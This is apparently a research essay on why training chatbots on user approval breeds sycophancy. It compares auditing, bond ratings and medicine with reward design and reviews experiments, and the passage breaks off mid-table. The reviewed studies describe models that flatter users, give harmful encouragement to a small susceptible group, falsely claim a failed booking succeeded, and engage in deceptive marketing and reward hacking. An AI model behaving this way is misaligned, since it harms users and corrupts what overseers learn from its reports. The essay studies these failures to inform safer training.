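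Students preferred the professors who helped them with the current course. Professors' rank in student ratings correlated positively with their rank for students' results in that course (0.36) and negatively with their rank for students' results in later courses (−0.31). The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings. Even on the survey question about how much students had learned, professors with higher scores tended to have students who did worse later.

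Random assignment makes it unlikely that the best-rated professors had weaker students. But the academy did not randomize the ratings or how much they counted towards promotion, so the study shows that ratings were a poor guide to lasting learning, not that professors taught badly to win higher ratings. It also doesn't establish why ratings and lasting learning diverged. Carrell and West speculate that less experienced professors taught more closely to the exam, which all the professors could see in advance, while more experienced ones covered the ideas more broadly.

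The negative correlation may not apply to other subjects. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered all subjects, Carrell and West found only that ratings predicted later achievement poorly. Rewarding professors for exam results instead might not have helped either. Professors who ranked higher for their students' current results tended to rank lower for later results (a correlation of −0.68), although a more direct estimate was too imprecise to rule out no relationship.

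### What patients and students can judge

A chatbot trained on user clicks is more like these doctors and teachers than like an auditor, because the person who gives the reward also suffers if the advice is bad. A student who praises an easy calculus course may sincerely believe she has learned a lot, but she is the one who struggles in aeronautics a year later. Rules against bribery and opinion shopping don't help when the person giving the reward is honest but mistaken.

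The mistake is hard to correct because people often give ratings before they can tell how useful the teaching or advice was. Students usually rate a course before they take the next one, and a chatbot user may click thumbs-up seconds after reading the answer. Professional standards, colleagues and conscience can keep doctors and professors candid despite bad ratings, but a model has only what it learned in training, which includes those clicks.

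Ratings are still the best evidence on some questions. The survey that Fenton and colleagues used asked patients whether their doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them, and nobody can judge those things better than the patients. A patient knows when she couldn't follow an explanation, even if a panel of specialists would have found it clear. But she usually can't tell whether she needed a scan, and Fenton and colleagues cite several studies in which patient satisfaction had little or no relationship to the technical quality of care.

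Fenton and colleagues still want doctors to pay attention to patient satisfaction, but suggest relaxing the incentives attached to it so that a doctor can raise a patient's drinking, or the risks of a test the patient wants, with less worry about the score. A hospital could also choose questions about what the patient experienced, such as "Did the doctor explain the risks in a way you understood?" Asking the patient to rate all her health care from 0 to 10, as the survey also did, encourages her to judge the medical decisions too.

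## What do these reforms predict for AI training?

We can use past reforms of auditing, bond rating and medicine to make predictions about AI training that are specific enough to be proved wrong. We can't tell from these reforms what will happen in AI training, because auditors, bond raters and doctors differ from language models in obvious ways.

### Six predictions

1. Replacing the judge will do little if users still decide which model survives, because partner rotation leaves a company free to drop the whole audit firm. The AI equivalent is a developer that trains several versions of an assistant on hired raters' judgments, then releases whichever version users like best. If the released versions turn out nearly as sycophantic as ones trained on clicks, the prediction holds. If they stay well below that level, it fails. Chinese audits did improve around partner rotations, which counts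 somewhat against it.

2. Separation will work best when assignment, payment and checks against the truth change together, as they did in the Gujarat experiment. A developer would allocate responses to judges at random, pay judges an amount that doesn't depend on pleasing anyone, and recheck a sample of their verdicts against known answers. The experiment couldn't separate the effects of its parts, so this is partly a guess. A developer could make each change alone, then all three. If one change by itself brings nearly the whole reduction in sycophancy, the guess is wrong.

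3. Free choice of adviser will favour the lenient, because a bond issuer that can consult several agencies publishes the highest grade. Users who can switch assistants should drift towards the ones that agree with them. But an issuer profits from an inflated grade and a user doesn't profit from bad advice, so this prediction could easily fail. It would fail if users stayed with an assistant that corrects them, or came back to it after flattery had cost them something.

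4. Outside judges will make mistakes because they don't know the case, which is one explanation for the weaker early results of new audit firms in Italy. Hired raters should do worst on questions that depend on the user's circumstances, such as whether to leave a job, and should improve when they learn more about those circumstances. If they can predict how such advice turns out just as well without the background, ignorance isn't the problem.

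5. Judges will drift toward whoever appoints them, since forensic experts scored the same offenders differently depending on which side they thought they were working for. Raters working for a developer might come to favour answers that keep users talking or speak well of its products. In a fair test, the developer would hire one randomly chosen group of raters and a consumer organization would hire another, and both would judge the same responses under the same instructions. Matching ratings would count against the prediction.

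6. Dropping client ratings will reduce pandering but lose information about service, because patients can tell whether a doctor explained things clearly even when they can't tell whether they needed a scan. After a developer removes clicks from training, inappropriate agreement should fall, and more users should find the answers unclear or beside the point. Either half can fail without the other. The human evidence for less pandering is only correlational.

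### Selection without ambition

Much of the evidence from humans concerns people who want something, such as Prendergast's analyst, who wants his bonus, or an auditor who fears losing a client. A model in training need not want anything to become more flattering, because training makes flattery more common wherever it scores well, as the formulas of Shapira and colleagues show.

This makes some of the human evidence more relevant than the rest. Published grades can be inflated simply because issuers choose among rating agencies, even if every agency is honest and none acts out of greed or fear. By contrast, Chinese audit partners seem to have become more careful before a rotation because they expected a colleague to review the file. A planned check won't make a model more careful unless the model has learned to recognize such checks, so the results have to enter the score. Spot checks can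 still deter carelessness in human raters, because they can lose their jobs.

A model also has no career, so a developer that stops rewarding approval needn't worry that a talented model will leave for better pay, as the honest analyst does in Boot, Milbourn and Thakor's theory. But the model has no licence to lose and no colleagues to embarrass it, so nothing outside training restrains it when the reward is bad.

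Users' choices can bring back selection for sycophancy after training ends. Suppose a developer trains five versions of an assistant whose sycophancy rates vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the correlation between a version's sycophancy and its popularity is 0.5. Releasing the most popular version raises the expected rate by about 1.7 points. If each winner becomes the starting point for the next five versions and nothing else changes, ten rounds add about 17 points. Developers sometimes compare many more than five versions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) mentions that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers, before it released Llama 4. With 27 versions instead of five, each round in the example would add about 3 points.

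### Rewarding only what can be measured

Employers often pay a flat wage even when they could measure part of a job and reward it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain this with the example of a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not his courtesy, his attention to detail or the quality of his advice. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for a flat wage. He finds an hour spent on speed as tiring as an hour spent on care, and will divide his work between them as the owner asks.

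If the owner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, the builder spends every hour on speed, because only speed raises his pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless to the owner without some care, so the best bonus is zero, however accurately the owner can measure punctuality.

Real jobs are seldom this extreme, but the general result is that an employer should reward a measurable task less strongly when it takes attention away from tasks that are hard to measure. If work on the measurable task also helps with the others, the employer can reward it more strongly.

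A user's click is fairly good evidence that an answer pleased the user, but much weaker evidence that it was correct. The theory therefore implies that training should give clicks little weight where pleasing the user competes with informing the user, even though clicks are plentiful and easy to collect. There is less reason for caution where the two go together, as when the assistant explains something clearly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, draw the same lesson for AI in general, using the example of a self-driving car. A designer can easily reward the car for arriving quickly but not for accommodating other drivers, so the designer may need to limit the reward for speed.

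Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the theory directly to reward models. They give each quality of an answer an effective weight, which determines how much effort the model puts into it:

- λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* for a quality that the reward measures
- (1 − λ)*w* for a quality that it doesn't

Here *w* is how much the developer values the quality, *r* is how much weight the reward gives it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the reward, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the model's behaviour.

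Suppose the developer values accuracy and pleasantness equally, with *w* at 1 for both. The reward measures only pleasantness, with *r* at 1, and λ is 0.5. Pleasantness has an effective weight of 1, and accuracy has 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the model puts 80% of its effort into pleasantness and 20% into accuracy, although the developer wanted an even split. Adding an equally strong reward for accuracy restores the even split.

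Wang and Huang overgeneralize when they conclude that a model will put excessive effort into any measured quality that the reward overvalues. Effort is limited, so a model can shift it from a quality that the reward overvalues slightly to one that the reward overvalues greatly. Their account of sycophancy still holds because it involves only two qualities, and the reward overvalues the user's satisfaction relative to accuracy.

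The word "effort" is also an awkward fit. A builder has limited hours, but agreeing with a user takes a model about as much computation as correcting one. The two goals conflict because an answer can't both endorse a false claim and correct it. Wang and Huang reply that the model need not literally divide up its effort, as long as it behaves as if it did. This standard defence in economics depends on the predictions coming true, and their paper contains no experiments.

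Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other remedies for tasks that are hard to measure. One is to give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An AI developer can't easily divide the work this way, because the same answer has to be both clear and correct, but it can ask users to judge clarity and specialists to judge correctness. If it then combines their ratings into one score, a clear but wrong answer can score as well as a correct one that is harder to follow.

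An employer can also restrict what workers do instead of paying them to act differently. Shapira and colleagues analyse a similar restriction on AI training, which may not raise a model's agreement with false claims above its starting level. They prove that the least disruptive way to enforce this restriction is to subtract a penalty from the score of agreeing answers. If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correction, the penalty is 0.5. The developer still needs a reliable way to tell which claims are false and which answers agree with them.

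### Gaps in the instructions

An employment contract can't cover every situation, and neither can a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that even careful designers should therefore expect rewards to be wrong in places. They acknowledge that employees have interests of their own, while a model gets its goal from its designer. But they argue that a conflict still arises whenever the stated reward differs from what people really want, because behaviour that earns a high reward can then leave people worse off.

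Contracts between people work even though they are incomplete, because outside rules and customs fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, though the contract never mentions vases. If she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

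Advice has similar gaps. An auditor knows to report a fraud that isn't on the checklist. But if a developer's checklist for raters covers factual errors and not bad plans, training may not reduce the model's praise for bad plans, however independent the raters are. The robot is a pessimistic comparison for a modern assistant, which was trained on a great deal of text about how good advisers behave. But a model can describe the right behaviour and still do something else if training has rewarded it.

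Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an idea from economics, to "sell the firm to the agent", which for AI means rewarding a system for the wider results of its work. They suggest that a photo-tagging system might learn from advertising revenue, network growth and bad publicity as well as from its tags. For an assistant this could backfire, since revenue would reward flattery if flattered users stayed longer. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also cite research suggesting that chasing clicks can damage a social network's long-term engagement, so results measured over a year might be safer to reward than results measured over a day.

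### When the developer appoints the judges

In Gujarat, the researchers who assigned the auditors did not profit from false reports. An AI developer, however, chooses the raters, writes their instructions and earns money when people use the model. Replacing users with hired raters therefore moves control of the reward from one interested party to another. The developer can lose customers if the model gives bad advice, but it gains from flattery as long as users enjoy it and don't notice the harm.

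Other writers have applied the lessons of auditing and credit rating to AI, but mainly to outside tests of AI systems rather than to the judgments used in training. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) blames the rating agencies' failure before the 2008 crisis on weak competition and the agencies' protection from lawsuits, and treats that failure as a warning about private regulators. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that developers can't credibly evaluate their own products, just as companies can't audit their own accounts, and proposes combining independent experts with automated judges.

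Formal independence may not be enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and AI companies, but warns that an auditor might still feel that future work or access depends on favourable findings. Developers control this access, and researchers who probe a model risk losing it or facing legal threats, according to work cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

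*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed design that resembles the Gujarat reform. AI companies now choose and pay their own evaluators. Under the proposal, they would pay compulsory fees into a pool, and a separate administrator would assign an evaluator to each job. A company could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement. The pool would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, regardless of whether the results were favourable or how many faults they found. A separate body would review the quality of their work, but the design has no equivalent of Gujarat's bonus for accuracy. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies needed for the design don't yet exist or lack the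 necessary authority.

There are practical objections to extending this design to training. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to a particular version of a system in a particular use, but training changes the model continually. Outside judges would have to work inside the developer's process, on unreleased models, and could delay the work. It would be less intrusive to let the developer hire its own raters and have an outside body recheck a random sample of their verdicts, much as the engineering colleges rechecked pollution readings.

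### What is easier to test in AI

AI developers can run experiments that would be impractical with auditors or doctors. The Gujarat study had too few plants to test each part of the reform, but a developer can randomly assign thousands of responses to different judges. If one kind of judge approves 30% of sycophantic answers and another approves 28%, about 8,000 independent judgments from each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. A developer would need more judgments if a few raters supplied most of them, because each rater's habits would then affect many judgments.

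A developer can also hide the user's opinion from the rater. If a user writes "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney", the developer can show the rater only the question and the answer, with any "you're right" removed. The rater then can't reward agreement out of kindness to the user, though a rater who also thinks the capital is Sydney will still approve the mistake. This works less well for personal advice, because a rater judging whether someone should leave a job needs to know the person's situation, which will often reveal the answer the person wants.

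Developers can also rerun training from the same model with the same prompts, changing only the judge, whereas nobody can rerun a company's history with a different auditor. Wang and Huang call AI behaviour "perfectly replicable", which is too strong, because two training runs can differ by chance even with the same judge. A convincing comparison needs several runs for each kind of judge, and the largest models may be too expensive to train that often.

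## What changes when user ratings are limited or removed from training?

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing its update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, three days after finishing the release. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI partly blamed a new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

### How clicks entered the GPT-4o update

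OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

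OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It didn't publish the signals' weights or a comparison with the same update trained without the clicks, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the clicks caused.

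*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI post from a few days earlier, describes clicks as one of the ways the company normally shapes its models. If so, earlier and less flattering models had learned from clicks too, and the weight given to clicks probably mattered more than whether they were included. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, is more pessimistic. He considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

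The dilution that OpenAI describes is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose the primary signal scores agreement with a false claim 0.4 lower than a correction, while the user signal scores it 0.6 higher. If the user signal has a share *w* of the total weight, the combined advantage of agreeing is

0.6*w* − 0.4(1 − *w*) = *w* − 0.4

Once the user signal's weight exceeds 40%, the combined reward is therefore higher for agreement than for correction, even though the primary signal still rewards correction as strongly as before.

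The user signal does damage even when its weight is well below 40%. Suppose half the model's answers agree with the false claim before preference training, and the optimization strength β is 2. Under the idealized formula of Shapira and colleagues, training on the primary signal alone would reduce agreement to 31%. Giving the user signal a 20% weight would reduce it only to 40%. A developer who checked only whether the reward still favoured correction would miss this nine-point difference.

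The threshold also depends on how strongly users favour agreement. If their ratings favoured it by 1.6 instead of 0.6, the reward would start to favour agreement once those ratings had a weight above 20%.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch specifically measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

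OpenAI's A/B tests generally measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. The new reward had already trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks, so good results in these tests were weak evidence that its advice had improved. Even if clicks had been removed from the reward, the launch decision would still have depended partly on the same users' approval.

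Since then, OpenAI has promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B tests look good. This gives the expert testers more influence over releases. They are still OpenAI's employees, but the model didn't learn to please them during training.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had produced much worse behaviour in a simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they used language models to play the users and trained other models on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The main model they trained, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, had already been through safety training and at the start behaved well in almost every situation.

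Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When a flight-booking tool failed, it claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. It also learned to agree with extreme political views.

In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. The formula of Shapira and colleagues helps explain this because it gives the best response to each prompt separately. A small group's ratings can therefore determine how the model treats that group if the prompt reveals who belongs to it.

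A developer who looks only at averages could easily miss such behaviour. If a model went from never harming that 2% to always harming them, its overall rate of harmful answers would rise by only two percentage points. When Williams and colleagues ran standard sycophancy and toxicity tests on their models, the scores often barely changed.

They also tried to make the ratings safer to use. Adding safety examples improved the models' scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the model stopped lying about bookings but began another form of deception, steering users away from making them.

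The researchers told the simulated users what to reward, and they concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what training can do with such ratings, but they don't measure how often real people give them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) later found a similar trade-off with simulated customers and voters. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and misleading behaviour emerged even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

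Training on ratings from hired raters should produce less of this targeting, because the model usually has a lot of information about the user from the conversation and none about the rater. It can therefore learn only the tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues point out that this protection weakens when raters judge their own conversations, as in author-coupled labelling.

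### Five ways to limit the user's influence

| What the developer does | What it gains | What information it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves ratings out of the reward | Users can no longer reward agreement directly | Users' own view of tone and usefulness |
| Caps their weight | A smaller push toward agreement | Some of that view, and some of the other signals' influence |
| Uses complaints only to find faults | Reports of errors that other judges miss | Praise, including praise that was deserved |
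| Collects ratings after the outcome | Ratings that reflect whether the advice worked | Ratings of advice whose results come late or never |
| Labels how suggestible each judge is | It can keep all the ratings | Little, if the labels are accurate |

### Leaving ratings out or capping their weight

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The versions differed only in the weight given to "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users can attach to an answer. That weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while all three versions had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

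| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model said "bye" more often because users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, which means a model can earn more predicted hearts by saying goodbye. At the highest weight, the model sometimes repeated its farewells to a user who hadn't finished.

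Users react with a heart to only about one message in a thousand, so even the 28% increase added fewer than three hearts per 10,000 messages. The smaller increase could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

Han and colleagues found that their reward model, trained on Love reactions, was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones and tended to penalize appropriate refusals. They did not measure sycophancy. The most visible effect on the assistant was a more cheerful tone, and Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Leaving these reactions out of training would therefore lose little information about accuracy but some information about which tone people enjoy, which matters to someone who wants company more than advice.

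The results also support capping the weight rather than making it large, since the version with a weight of 0.1 kept most of its helpfulness score and showed no obvious repetition. But a cap of 0.1 isn't a general safety limit, because the effect depends on which behavior the reaction rewards and how strongly. As an alternative, Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer already scores highly for helpfulness, so that charm can't make up for a bad answer.

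Ratings can influence which version a developer releases even when they aren't part of the reward. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's assistant, the Love reward model's predictions had a 0.95 correlation with users' actual reactions. The researchers suggest using the model to block releases that would lower the Love rate, alongside checks for accuracy and safety.

Leaving ratings out of training can also only partly fix sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in their models was present before preference training began. Similarly, when Medicare removed pain ratings from hospital payments, it took away one incentive but left doctors' existing prescribing habits in place.

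### Using complaints to find faults

OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could ignore praise and use complaints to decide which answers need checking. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how much written complaints help a model revise an answer. They planted errors in 2,000 answers, such as a missing safety condition in a database command, and asked models to improve the answers with and without a simulated user's comment. A large model fixed 96% of the errors with the comment and 86% without it. A small model fixed 78% with the comment and 43% without it.

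With complaints from real conversations, the large model resolved 89% of the issues instead of 70%, and the small one resolved 53% instead of 26%. These figures are less certain because an AI judge determined whether each new answer addressed the complaint, and its judgments matched those of human checkers only weakly on the real conversations. Addressing a complaint can also make an answer worse. For example, if a user wrongly objects that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a model can address the objection by agreeing.

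The complaints contained information that an AI judge often missed. When only the large model's revision with the complaint had resolved the issue, a separate AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time. A developer that relied entirely on such a judge could throw away real improvements.

Better revisions don't guarantee better training results. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most complaints followed unsatisfactory answers. It also found that training on the complaints improved results on MTBench but not on a harder benchmark. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes learning from users' follow-up messages without any other supervision. That would remove the reviewer who could tell a justified complaint from an unjustified one, which matters for sycophancy.

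The reviewer matters because training on complaints can favour agreement, just as training on praise can. Suppose users press thumbs-down on 10% of corrections and 2% of answers that agree with their mistakes. If every complaint automatically lowers the score, training will favour agreement even if it ignores every thumbs-up. If a complaint instead sends the answer to someone who checks the facts, the correction can keep its score. Even then, the developer will hear little about flattery, because a user who believes his business plan is brilliant has no reason to complain when the model praises it.

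### Waiting for the outcome

Users could give more useful ratings after finding out whether the advice was good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with shopping assistants. They scored a purchase −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer needed and up to 1 if it was suitable, depending on whether the customer paid the lowest available price. Buying nothing scored 0.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. An honest assistant says so, and the customer buys nothing, for a score of 0. A dishonest assistant says that the cheapest television has 8K, so the customer buys it expecting a score of 1. If she rates the assistant immediately, the lie scores 1 and the honest answer scores 0. If she rates it after the television arrives, the lie scores −1 and the honest answer still scores 0.

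Waiting for real purchases would be slow, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate the customer's decision and its result before a simulated customer gave the rating. The simulated result must not depend on what the assistant claimed about the product. Otherwise, lying would improve the result as well as the customer's expectations. An inaccurate simulator can still produce wrong ratings, but with this separation the assistant can't raise its rating by misleading the customer about the outcome.

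The researchers then tested two assistants with 200 people, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants barely distinguished between the two assistants until they learned whether the product met their needs. This is a serious problem for developers who rely on immediate clicks or on A/B tests that end before users discover their mistakes.

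The gain was smaller on a separate test of sycophancy. The original model scored 68.5%, where lower is better. Training on immediate ratings raised the score to 70.0%, and training on later ratings lowered it to 66.7%. Training the model to be honest about televisions doesn't seem to have made it much more likely to disagree with people.

Shopping also suits delayed ratings unusually well, because a buyer can check whether a television has 8K. Someone who follows advice to leave a job may not know for years whether it was right, and a simulator would need to know a lot about her to guess. Even sound advice can fail through bad luck, and if it works out 70% of the time, three in ten of the people who follow it will have a reason to rate it poorly.

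### Telling the model how suggestible its judge is

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) keeps the flawed ratings but adds a description of the judge's weakness to each training prompt. When the model is in use, the developer instead describes a judge without that weakness, hoping the model will behave accordingly.

Researchers tested this on one-digit addition. A simulated user offered an answer, which was wrong about half the time, and the model had to say whether it was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the judge was. A label in the prompt gave this suggestibility as a percentage. After training, they set the label to 0%, which the model had never seen.

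False agreement fell to 21.6% on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained on the same rewards without labels. These seem to be shares of all the problems, so the model trained without labels accepted nearly every mistake. Random labels made almost no difference, which suggests that the model responded to what the labels meant. But the result was unreliable, because three of the nine training runs kept the original model's tendency to agree.

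The reward design made the task easier than it may sound. Half of the training labels described judges who still gave more reward for rejecting a wrong answer than for accepting it, so the model had direct practice at correcting people when the label was low. Without labels, always agreeing and checking every sum both averaged about 1.06 points per problem, so the basic reward gave the model no reason to stop agreeing. Real users' clicks may reward flattery much more consistently.

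In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted writing and labelled the slant. When then asked for unbiased writing, the model scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% when trained without labels. Before any training on the slanted writing, it had scored 82.0%. Labelling the slanted writing repaired only part of the harm, and leaving it out would have been better for even-handedness.

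A developer would also have to know how suggestible each user was. Harris and colleagues argue that describing a flaw in the feedback is easier than removing it, which seems plausible for a known bias. They acknowledge that the labels could be wrong, and that a model might give little weight to the description of an ideal judge if no such judge had ever trained it.

### What OpenAI has promised

In its April 2025 post, OpenAI said it was changing how it collected and used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on clicks. In May it still listed whether users like an answer among the things it considers when choosing rewards. OpenAI made these statements voluntarily in the weeks after an embarrassing failure, so they are poor evidence of how any company trains its models now.

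Long-term satisfaction also differs from the later ratings that Liang and colleagues used, because their participants learned whether the product met their needs before they rated the assistant again. A ChatGPT user can stay satisfied for months without learning that a piece of advice was wrong, and may return more often because the assistant flatters them.

Regulators would have trouble limiting the influence of user ratings. A law requiring companies to get users' consent before training on their conversations would protect privacy and reduce the amount of feedback, but a company could still give the remaining feedback any weight it liked. A legal cap on that weight would be hard to set, because a 20% weight can be harmless in one system and decisive in another. It would be more useful to require developers to train a smaller model with and without user ratings, then report how much inappropriate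 agreement each version produced.

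## Can rewards based on correct answers stop an AI from flattering?

A developer who stops rewarding an AI for users' approval has to reward it for something else. In Gujarat, auditors earned a bonus when their results matched a measurement that someone else took later. The nearest equivalent in AI training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answers. Agreeing with the user then earns no reward unless the user is right.

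### How a verifiable reward trains a model

A widely used algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It repeats four steps for each problem:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the group's average.
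4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, with limits on how far the model can move at once.

The standard formula for the third step is

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a user writes: "An $80 jacket is 25% off, and I get another 20% off at the till. That's 45% off, so I'll pay $44, right?" The correct price is $48, because the second discount applies to $60. The model writes eight answers. Two give $48, five agree with the user, and one contains a different mistake. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

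| Answer | How many of the eight | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the user's approval were the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $48 (correct) | 2 | 1 | +1.73 | −1.29 |
| $44 (the user's answer) | 5 | 0 | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| $50 (another mistake) | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.29 |

The last column assumes that the user approves only of answers that agree with them. Training on the same eight answers would then push the model towards $44 instead of $48.

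The program checks only the final number. A response that calls the user a natural mathematician and then answers $48 gets the same score as one that plainly corrects the mistake, so RLVR can leave a lot of flattery in place even when it works.

With GRPO, the model also learns only from differences in reward within a group. If all eight answers are $44, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that gives the correct answer 3% of the time would produce no correct answers in about 78% of its groups. RLVR may therefore be slow to correct a model that nearly always gives in, unless the developer first uses SFT to make correct answers more common.

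### When no user is mistaken

Ordinary RLVR may do little about sycophancy, because its training problems probably rarely include a user's mistaken opinion. In a textbook version of the jacket problem, the model would be given the price and the discounts and have to calculate the total. It could solve thousands of such problems without having to contradict anyone.

The effect of training on textbook problems on how a model responds to mistaken users depends on what it carries over to those conversations. A model that gets better at percentages may be harder to talk out of a correct answer. But nearly everything a textbook problem states is true, so the same training could also strengthen a habit of assuming that the prompt is correct.

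Yang and colleagues tested two open models before and after an RLVR stage that followed preference training. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | OLMo 3 before RLVR | OLMo 3 after | Tülu 3 before RLVR | Tülu 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with users' opinions | 81.8% | 93.5% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Giving up correct answers after a rebuttal | 63.8% | 67.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Social sycophancy in personal advice | 87.9% | 86.8% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

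Tülu 3 barely changed. OLMo 3 became clearly more likely to agree with users' opinions and somewhat more likely to give up correct answers, although users did not influence the reward. Its social sycophancy fell slightly overall, but rose on some measures. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, it emotionally validated the poster 82% of the time after RLVR, down from 88%, but accepted the poster's framing 74% of the time, up from 71%.

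The opinion questions have no correct answers, so rewarding correct answers to other problems doesn't directly train a model to handle them better. If RLVR taught OLMo 3 to treat whatever the prompt states as true, that could explain the increase. The rebuttal result could have another explanation. That test counts only questions the model answered correctly at first, and if RLVR helped OLMo 3 solve harder problems, some of its new correct answers may have been easy for a rebuttal to overturn.

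Yang and colleagues tested neither explanation. They couldn't score the RLVR data for sycophancy as they had the SFT and preference data, because developers release the prompts and rewards for RLVR without the model's answers. They also had only one RLVR run for each model, so some of the difference between OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 may be due to chance. The checkpoints and prompts are public, so someone could rerun RLVR with a mistaken user added to some of the problems.

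### Adding the mistaken user

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, trained models on questions that do include pressure from a user. In some, the user challenges a correct answer ("Are you sure?"), and in others the question itself contains a mistake.

Their method, SMART, first has the model explore many lines of reasoning for each question, branching more where it is unsure how to continue. A line of reasoning earns 1 if it ends in the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. Each step also earns a progress reward for reducing uncertainty about the answer. For example, a step that narrows four equally likely answers to two reduces uncertainty from 2 bits to 1, so it earns 1 bit before scaling. The progress reward alone could also reward a step that made the model certain of the user's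 wrong answer, so the reward for the final answer has to prevent that. The researchers then use reinforcement learning to train the model on the recorded reasoning and its rewards.

They tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

| Condition | LLaMA2, challenged | Mistral, challenged | Qwen2.5, challenged | LLaMA2, mistake in question | Mistral, mistake in question | Qwen2.5, mistake in question |
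|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
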